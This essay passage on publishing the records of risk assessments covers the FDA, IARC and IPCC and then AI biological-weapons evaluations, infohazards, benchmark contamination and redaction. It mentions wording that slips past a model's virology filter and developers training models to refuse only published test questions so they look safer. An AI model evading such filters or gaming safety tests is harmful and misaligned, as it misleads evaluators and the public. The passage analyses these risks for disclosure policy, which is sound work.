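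A doctor who read only the decision would have learned that the FDA considered the drug reasonably likely to help. The FDA's published summary review shows that the reviewers disputed this judgment. It also describes Unger's appeal, in which he denied that the measured dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict any benefit. Readers could then judge how much weight to give the approval before the new trial's results were available.

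Even this record omitted emails that Sarepta's executives had sent directly to Woodcock, complaining about the reviewers' requests and repeatedly pleading for approval. The public saw those emails only after a freedom-of-information request, as Pink Sheet's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often* describes. The law covers the formal review, but a company's informal contacts with the decision-maker can matter just as much.

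There is no sign that the prospect of publication made the senior reviewers timid. By 2016 the law had been in force for nearly nine years, and Unger still wrote a long attack on a superior's reasoning. Pink Sheet's *Sarepta’s Aftermath* (2016) reports that John Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs, wrote to Califf about the danger of leaving the office in Woodcock's hands after Jenkins retired. In the same article, Califf and others say that staff had put the dispute behind them. Unger was still openly critical at a later conference. When the approval's value as a precedent came up there, the answer was "We hope not", the phrase in the headline of Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent*.

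These were senior officials with secure careers, and a junior statistician might have felt less free. But Borio's board was worried about a chilling effect from inside the agency. It thought staff had held back because a powerful superior had made a preference clear, which can happen whether or not the agency publishes the record.

Publication did not give the dissenters more power over later decisions. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* describes how some FDA staff saw Sarepta's application to sell golodirsen, a similar drug, as a chance to correct what they considered the earlier mistake. Unger objected to relying on the same unproven marker, this time for a drug that raised concerns about infections and kidney damage. The FDA at first refused approval, then granted it in 2019 after Sarepta appealed. Peter Stein, the official who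 upheld the appeal, pointed out that Sarepta was late in carrying out the required eteplirsen trial, which was meant to settle the argument. Readers of the published files could see this delay, and could see that the FDA had overruled the same objection twice.

### What the glyphosate drafts revealed

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) asks panels of independent scientists whether substances can cause cancer. In March 2015 a panel from 11 countries classed glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in people. The classification describes how strong the evidence is, not how many cancers the substance causes. Regulators in the United States and Europe reached more reassuring conclusions.

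IARC publishes the evidence and the reasoning but not the deliberation. Its panels may use only publicly available studies, so that others can check their conclusions. It keeps drafts and discussions confidential to protect the scientists from interference by interested parties, and IARC (2018) says the US National Research Council does much the same. However, Monsanto, the company with the most at stake, sent an observer to the 2015 meeting. Observers have access to every draft, though IARC forbids them to discuss the proceedings outside.

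When people requested panel members' documents under American freedom-of-information laws, IARC advised the scientists not to release them, as Kelland reported in *WHO Cancer Agency Asked Experts to Withhold Weed-Killer Documents*. It also told them it did not encourage keeping working drafts after publication. If every member had followed that advice, historians would have depended on IARC for any account of how the text developed.

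Lawsuits defeated the policy of keeping drafts confidential. By October 2017, at least 184 people in California were suing Monsanto over cancers they blamed on Roundup, and they cited IARC's verdict on glyphosate. Monsanto obtained a draft of the assessment through the litigation, and the court's confidentiality order no longer covered its chapter on animal studies. *In glyphosate review, WHO cancer agency edited out ‘non-carcinogenic’ findings* (Reuters, 2017) compared that chapter with the published text and identified ten significant changes. Each change deleted a conclusion that glyphosate did not cause tumours, or replaced it with a neutral conclusion or one that it did.

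Six of the ten changes followed from a single decision, so the fact that all ten went in one direction is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. In those six places, the draft had repeated other scientists' conclusion that glyphosate was harmless. In the final text, the panel explained instead that it could not evaluate the study because a review article gave too little data. A Monsanto scientist had co-written that article. Once the panel decided it could not rely on the article, all six passages had to change in the same direction. IARC (2017) gave this explanation five days after the Reuters story, whose claims it called false. The published report already gave readers the reason for these six changes, and the draft added only that the panel had changed its mind.

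IARC's reply is weaker on the rest. For two mouse studies, the panel added new statistical calculations that showed significant effects where the draft had reported none. The agency answered that panels may carry out their own analyses, which is true, but it did not explain why the panel had done so here. The panel also deleted a sentence saying that a group of pathologists had unanimously agreed that glyphosate had not caused abnormal growths in one study's mice. There may have been a good reason for that too, but a reader of the final report would not have known that the draft had been changed.

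Reuters could not see the other chapters, so nobody outside the process could tell whether changes elsewhere had gone the other way. Selection may also have occurred earlier. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of Monsanto that published *Reuters report that IARC ‘edited out’ findings is a false narrative* (2017), says documents released in 2019 revealed the company's close relationship with the reporter. Such a relationship would not make the comparison of the two texts wrong, but it would help explain why the public saw this part of the record first, along with a Monsanto executive's accusation that the panel had "manipulated and distorted scientific data".

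The scientists' edits did not carry their names, but this protected them less than IARC had hoped. The agency regards every change as the work of the whole panel. But the members' identities were public, so Reuters approached 16 of them and asked who had changed what, and why. None would or could answer. Monsanto's lawyers asked similar questions under oath of Charles Jameson, who had chaired the group on animal studies and was by then an expert witness for the plaintiffs. He did not know who had made the edits, or when or why. The lawyers questioned another member, Aaron Blair, for three hours and 40 minutes. When asked afterwards whether anything they had shown him had changed the opinions he held at the meeting, Blair answered "No". Meanwhile, members of Congress began investigating American funding of IARC.

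A short published note on each important change, attributed to the panel, would have answered most of these questions in advance. Monsanto had a great deal of money at stake and would not have been satisfied, but the scientists could have pointed to the note instead of having to remember, years later, why a sentence was removed.

Other assessors of glyphosate kept much fuller public records than IARC. According to Reuters, the European Food Safety Authority said anyone could follow its assessment from start to finish on its website, and the US Environmental Protection Agency published a 1,261-page transcript of its scientific advisers' three-day meeting. Their verdicts were more reassuring than IARC's, but this should not be attributed to their openness. The agencies also considered different evidence, including industry studies that IARC could not use because the public could not read them.

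### Seventy-eight thousand comments on the climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes more of its deliberation than any of the other three. Scientists write its reports by assessing published research, and anyone who claims relevant expertise can comment on the drafts. When a report comes out, the panel releases the first and second drafts and every comment with the authors' reply. It keeps the drafts private until then because, as IPCC (2021) explains, they are unfinished and may not yet meet its standards of accuracy.

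IPCC (2024) counts 78,007 comments on the physical science part of the Sixth Assessment Report: 23,462 on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 from governments on the final draft. That part had 234 authors, so there were about 330 comments per author. The entire Fifth Assessment Report received 142,610 comments, according to the Global CCS Institute. In a survey of authors, IPCC (2023) found that the workload was a heavy burden on them. The number of comments rose by more than 260% between the fourth and sixth reports.

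That labour has helped outsiders trace how an error got through. In 2007 the IPCC wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The archive later showed that reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, and a committee of the world's science academies concluded in 2010 that the authors had not dealt with the comments properly. Critics of climate science exploited the error, but the archive also showed where the process had failed, which a correction alone could not have done. Even a large archive does not guarantee that anyone will read the relevant comment in time to prevent a mistake.

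Political scientists have used the archive to look for the kind of pressure that career-concerns models predict. They compared the comments with the changes that IPCC authors made, and found that authors favoured comments from their own governments enough to alter the substance of the text. Publishing the comments did not prevent this bias, but it allowed researchers to measure it. Direct pressure from governments was an unlikely cause, because authors who worked for a government did not show the same favouritism. The political scientists think that independent experts were responding to the career rewards a government can offer. The Reserve Bank presidents at the Federal Reserve seem to have behaved similarly, as they began to follow unemployment in their own regions once people could read their words.

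The archive is incomplete. Robertson (2025), in *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, reports that comments by a vice-chair of the group on reducing emissions were missing from the published file for the group's report. Robertson, who had been a lead author, had kept a copy of the comments from the panel's internal system and posted it. The panel may have made a clerical mistake, but an outsider with only the public file could not have noticed the omission.

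The IPCC's public record is thinnest for the most political stage of its work, the approval of each report's Summary for Policymakers, which is the part ministers and journalists are most likely to read. GERICS's *IPCC AR6 made easy* explains that governments must approve every sentence, while the authors decide whether proposed amendments are scientifically correct. These sessions are closed to the public and the press. Diplomats can therefore make concessions that they might refuse to make in front of an audience at home, and the approved text binds governments to the findings in a way that an ordinary scientific paper does not. But the closed sessions also mean that the IPCC's archive, which gives reasons for thousands of minor edits to the chapters, has no comparable account of why a government wanted a word changed in the summary.

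### Who obtained the record, and what they did with it

| | Who wanted the record | Names attached | Main results of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 update | Anti-nuclear groups, a senator | Yes, in internal papers | Demands for new hearings; support for a better study |
| Eteplirsen | Congress, through a general law | Yes, senior officials on both sides | Readers saw the dissent; the approval stood |
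| Glyphosate drafts | Monsanto, journalists | Not on the edits, though members were known | Attacks on the panel; some unexplained changes exposed |
| IPCC comments | The panel itself, later critics and researchers | Reviewers, but not the author of each reply | Neglected warnings traced; a bias measured |

In all four cases, confidentiality kept out the public more reliably than it kept out people with a stake in the result. The nuclear industry commented on drafts of the WASH-740 update months before the AEC told a campaigner that no new report existed. Monsanto's observer could read IARC's drafts, Sarepta's executives could write to Woodcock, and governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries. An AI company's managers and commercial staff will likewise know about an assessment long before outsiders do. If the company keeps its record closed to protect reviewers from interference, it needs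 to show that this also protects them from insiders who want the product released.

Hostile readers quoted selectively from open and secret records alike. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the worst case from the public 1957 report without its low probability. Secrecy made the problem worse with the glyphosate draft, because one side's lawyers obtained it first and readers had only one chapter to judge from. The AEC's experience suggests that secrecy can also do harm after it ends, because by the time the AEC's papers came out, critics could hold the concealment against it. A developer can reduce the damage from selective quotation by publishing each alarming figure with its probability, or with a statement that the probability is unknown, and each objection with its answer. If a company had already published the objection in Adeyemi's memo along with its reply, a leak of the memo would give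 a journalist little new to report.

Disclosure never overturned the original verdict in these cases. It exposed weak reasoning or a neglected warning, and once it helped bring about a better study. This benefit is more modest than supporters of openness sometimes promise, but it improves the next assessment. Disclosure also looks more contentious in these cases than it usually is, because an assessment becomes a case history mainly when people fight over it. The FDA has published many reviews that hardly anyone outside medicine has heard of. Judging the drawbacks of openness from eteplirsen and glyphosate alone would leave out all the records that caused no trouble.

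## Dangerous details: what a full record could give away

The full record of a test of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons might contain details that would help someone make one. The FDA didn't face this risk when it published its reviewers' disagreement over eteplirsen, because nobody can use an argument about a muscle protein to hurt people. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

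### Which parts of the record are dangerous

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper lists many types, and three of them bear on risk assessments:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
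- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing is possible.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially effective option, even if the facts are already public. People who want to do harm have countless options to search through, and a list of society's worst weaknesses shortens the search.

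Most data hazards are in the evidence. In the invented company's file, they would include the volunteers' workable plans, the model's answers and any wording that gets past the virology filter. The argument is more likely to contain idea and attention hazards. A detailed threat model identifies which route to a weapon looks easiest and where an AI model would help most. Even if it drew entirely on published papers, it could save an attacker months.

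Votes and objections are mostly harmless, but an objection that the filter misses a certain kind of question shows readers how to get round it, and a decision to launch before repairing a weakness shows that the weakness is still there. Adeyemi's memo is a borderline case. The point about the two-hour limit is harmless, while the remark that the gap was still widening suggests that a patient user would get more help. That is a faint attention hazard, and most attackers would have guessed this already. A company therefore has to read each document before deciding what to publish, though it can expect to cut far more from the transcripts than from the memos.

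The Frontier Model Forum sorts material similarly. Its public tier includes the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Full threat models and detailed interpretation of results go to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses in a model stay private. This withholds much of the argument layer from the public, including some statistical reasoning that poses no hazard. The Forum does not assign reviewers' objections or votes to any tier.

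The brief also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. They have a good case, since a record of a model failing usually helps an attacker less than a record of it succeeding, and the public has to rely on the company's claim.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Biologists faced this problem in 2011, when laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu spreads in people. Before the teams published, the US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee.

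The board advised publishing the general conclusions of the H5N1 research but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). This was close to conclusions-only publication, for safety reasons. It withheld the hazardous data but released the idea that the virus could evolve to spread among mammals. Nobody had known this before, and the board thought health officials needed the warning.

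The government promised a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains why this failed. Export control laws normally exempt basic research, but only if researchers share their results freely. When the two teams reluctantly agreed to limit who could read their work, they lost the exemption and could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad. Even the foreign experts at the board's next meeting needed special licences to read the papers, and they had to hand back their paper copies. Officials told the board that legal and security obstacles made it impossible to share the details with some people and not others, which left only full publication or none.

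The board met again in March 2012, with revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons:

| | Majority (12) | Minority (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No, because the altered virus did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and airborne | Yes, because it appeared as pathogenic as the original |
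| Would the details help public health? | They might improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Probably not soon, and they might distract from natural mutations |

The majority also feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation on pandemic flu. The US government accepted the board's advice in April, as The Scientist reported. Fouchier still needed a Dutch export licence, but both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

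Between December and March the board received new evidence about the danger and also lost the option of restricted access, so nobody can tell how many votes each one changed. WRVO calls the loss of that option one big reason for the reversal. Both the majority and the minority urged the government to create a restricted-access channel for future cases. An AI company without one would probably move the other way, towards publishing nothing, because it owns the record and often has commercial reasons to keep it private.

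The board's own report is the most useful precedent for AI assessments because it describes a serious disagreement about a hazard without helping readers create that hazard. It gives the vote and the reasons on each side but doesn't name the voters or list the mutations. Readers still learn the main point in dispute, which was whether the altered virus was still highly pathogenic.

The biosecurity panel had much less control over timing. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* quotes David Relman, a member, complaining of having to discuss the issue "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By then the experiments were over and the papers were written. An AI developer can decide before a test which results it will publish in each form.

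Such cases are rare in biology as a whole. Harris (2016), a security researcher who gave evidence to the US National Academies, found that the government had asked the board to review only six papers in more than ten years. The number may be low partly because few people were looking. In a 2011 survey, only 11 of 127 journal editors had any experience of reviewing papers for biosecurity. Tests of AI models for weapons knowledge will produce dangerous material more often, because their designers set out to find it.

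### What developers disclose about biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up the most detailed standard for reporting such tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance to a threat:** what misuse the test is about, which scores would suggest that the model is or is not dangerous, and one example question with an answer.
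- **Construction and grading:** the number and format of the questions, how the developer set the grading rules, and how far graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to bring out its full ability.
- **Performance:** typical scores, the uncertainty in them, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how human experts, or some other comparison, did on the same test.
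- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what they meant.

STREAM's request for disagreements goes further than any of the laws and company policies described earlier, although STREAM is voluntary. Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. The score measures how well a company reports its tests, not whether the model is safe, so a poor test can earn full marks if the company describes it honestly. Trials with volunteers, like the invented company's, need further rules.

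STREAM lets developers redact the pathogen, the technique and most of the answer in an example question, provided that readers can still see how hard the task is. For other dangerous details, a developer loses no marks for leaving them out if it shows the material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) divides its tests by sensitivity into public tests, private tests of abilities with both good and harmful uses, and private tests that correspond directly to making harmful agents. It reports overall results for each kind.

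In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, applied it to reports on three models from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, and 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 at least partly, and the best for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. (Some criteria are alternatives, so all 28 never apply to one test.) Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the company would have reached a different conclusion.

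Much of the missing information could not have helped anyone make a weapon. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One of those comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, reading that the model is about as good as an expert gives a very different impression of the risk than reading that it is better than the last model.

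OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI used a format with one correct choice per question. When the test's designers later used their harder format, in which a model must find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used but had not warned that the easier one might hide an improvement.

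Security is a more plausible reason for leaving out example questions, but a weak one. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which recommended in March 2025, before their reports came out, that public reports include one question with the hazardous parts removed. The case for withholding fuller descriptions of elicitation is harder to judge, because they could help an attacker get more out of a model and could also be commercially valuable. The forum's experts disagreed about whether to publish them.

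These scores cover only three reports, now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting had become more detailed over time. They also chose companies that were among the most open, so the rest of the industry probably did worse.

### How published tests lose their value

Even a harmless test question can be worth keeping secret. Developers train models on text from the internet, and if that text includes a test and its answers, a model may score well from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge could then mean that the model is dangerous or just that it has seen the answers. A developer could also train its model to refuse the published questions while still answering similar ones, which would make the model look safer than it is.

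One sign of contamination is a gap between a model's results on public and private tests. The developer of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it had written itself. The tests may have measured different skills, so the gap does not prove that the model had seen the public questions.

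A common defence is the canary string, a unique code that test designers put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it has probably trained on text that included it. Researchers introduced the idea in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests.

Canary strings have had disappointing results. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, as several older models could. Blog posts about testing also contain the string, though, so a model that recites it may never have seen a test question. Google doesn't filter by canary string. It searches for the text of the test questions, which a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers the stronger method. This can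 catch questions copied without the string, but Google must have the questions to search for them, while filtering by canary string doesn't require that.

Canaries can also help to detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same code in its public files and on every unpublished question. If a model recites the code although its developers never had the public files, the designers suspect that the private questions have leaked. Using a different code for the private questions would make leaks easier to identify reliably. Designers can instead encrypt the test files and publish the key, as *BetterBench* (2024) suggests. This stops programs that collect web pages automatically, but not a person who wants the questions. Ordinary compression gives less protection, because some of those programs decompress files.

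Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that keeping the questions private closes only one of five routes to contamination. A model may also have trained on the papers the questions came from, on later news that reveals the answers, or on so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern. It may also find the answers during the test, for example by searching the web. Training on the source papers is a particular risk in biology, where experts usually base their questions on published research. None of the 41 documents that Angulo and colleagues reviewed addressed all five routes.

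To test a private model with private questions, either the evaluator must normally show the developer the questions or the developer must hand over the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid both, made in August 2026 by Google and partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They ran a small Gemini model against confidential tests inside a sealed computing environment, where Google could not read the questions and the evaluators could not copy the model. The environment was Google's own cloud service, however, so a sceptical evaluator would want someone else to verify that it was sealed.

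Contamination is a good reason to withhold a question bank, but not the rest of the record. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one example does little harm. A developer can release the remaining questions when it retires the test, if they contain no other hazard. It can publish a memo that criticises the test immediately, unless the memo quotes the questions.

### Redaction, annexes, restricted readers and delay

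The simplest way to handle a dangerous detail is to cut it. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published articles on a new form of botulinum toxin that resisted existing treatments, after the researchers agreed to remove its genetic sequence. Redaction works well in such a case because the danger lies in one item that can be separated from the rest. But it can fail if another publisher is less careful. Harris describes a journal that rejected a paper on a dangerous virus after it could not agree on cuts with the author. The author then published the paper elsewhere.

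Readers can also sometimes calculate what a company has redacted. Suppose a company tests its filter on five equally large groups of dangerous questions and reports that the filter blocks 92% overall. It publishes the rates for four groups, 97%, 96%, 98% and 95%, and redacts the fifth. The five rates must average 92%, so the missing one is 74%, and an attacker knows which group to try. Facts from a system card, a risk report and a reviewer's critique can likewise be harmless on their own but reveal redacted information when combined. The company therefore has to check each new document against everything already public.

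Visibly cutting details can draw attention to them. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary infers that the idea is valuable. The Frontier Model Forum's advice makes this worse in one respect, since it lets the amount of disclosure depend on the result. If a company names the models it tested except when one proves easy to exploit, readers can guess why a name is missing. The company would reveal less by always cutting the same kinds of detail, whether the results were reassuring or alarming.

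Outsiders also have to trust the company's reason for a cut. Bostrom treats the loss of intellectual property as a separate hazard that weakens a firm against its competitors but need not harm anyone else. Company guidance tends to blur this commercial risk with danger to the public. The forum's brief would keep some methods from the public because they are too sensitive or proprietary, and it gives misuse and commercial concerns together as reasons to keep training data private. Anthropic at least labelled each of its cuts to the Opus 4.6 report as one or the other. Harris found that in biology the researchers, editors and funding agencies who judged the danger of a paper all had an interest in publishing it. An AI company that judges its own record usually has an interest in withholding it, which is a reason to let an outsider check how it labels its cuts.

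Putting dangerous material in a separate, sensitive annex is often better than cutting it from a finished report. The main report has to make sense without the annex, so the company must decide early what its public argument depends on. An independent reader could then state whether anything in the annex changes the conclusion. STREAM's attestations work this way, and their value depends on the reader's independence, expertise and time. The reader should also explain which claims they checked and where they disagreed, because the public would learn almost nothing from a bare statement that testing "followed best practice".

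Some people must still be allowed to read the annex. The bird flu board learned that a government cannot improvise a system for restricted access in three months. AI companies are better placed because many already share confidential results with government institutes and outside evaluators, but they need to settle contracts and any export licences before a dispute begins. Harris sees a benefit in licensing because it gives officials an orderly legal way to decide who may read something.

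Each extra reader could leak the annex, but the added risk may be small. Suppose 200 employees can already read it, which is the minimum number of readers for a full risk report at Anthropic, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18%, and ten more equally careful readers would raise it to 19%. A bigger concern is that the company chooses the readers. The forum's trusted networks include other AI developers and "trusted members of the research community", and a company may find it easier to trust researchers who agree with it.

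Delaying publication makes sense when somebody can remove the hazard. The forum suggests that a company could share a weakness in a model more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The deadline pressures the company to fix the weakness, but if it fails to, publication exposes a working attack. A company cannot recall a model that anyone can download, so a weakness in one may stay useful to attackers for as long as people keep copies.

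Biological details may never become safe to publish. A method for making a virus more dangerous works just as well ten years later, and the hazard can grow, because instructions too incomplete for an amateur today might be enough for the same person with help from a better AI model. The Federal Reserve releases its transcripts on a fixed schedule, but a company could not do that with a biological annex. It would have to reread the annex first and might have to keep parts of it closed indefinitely.
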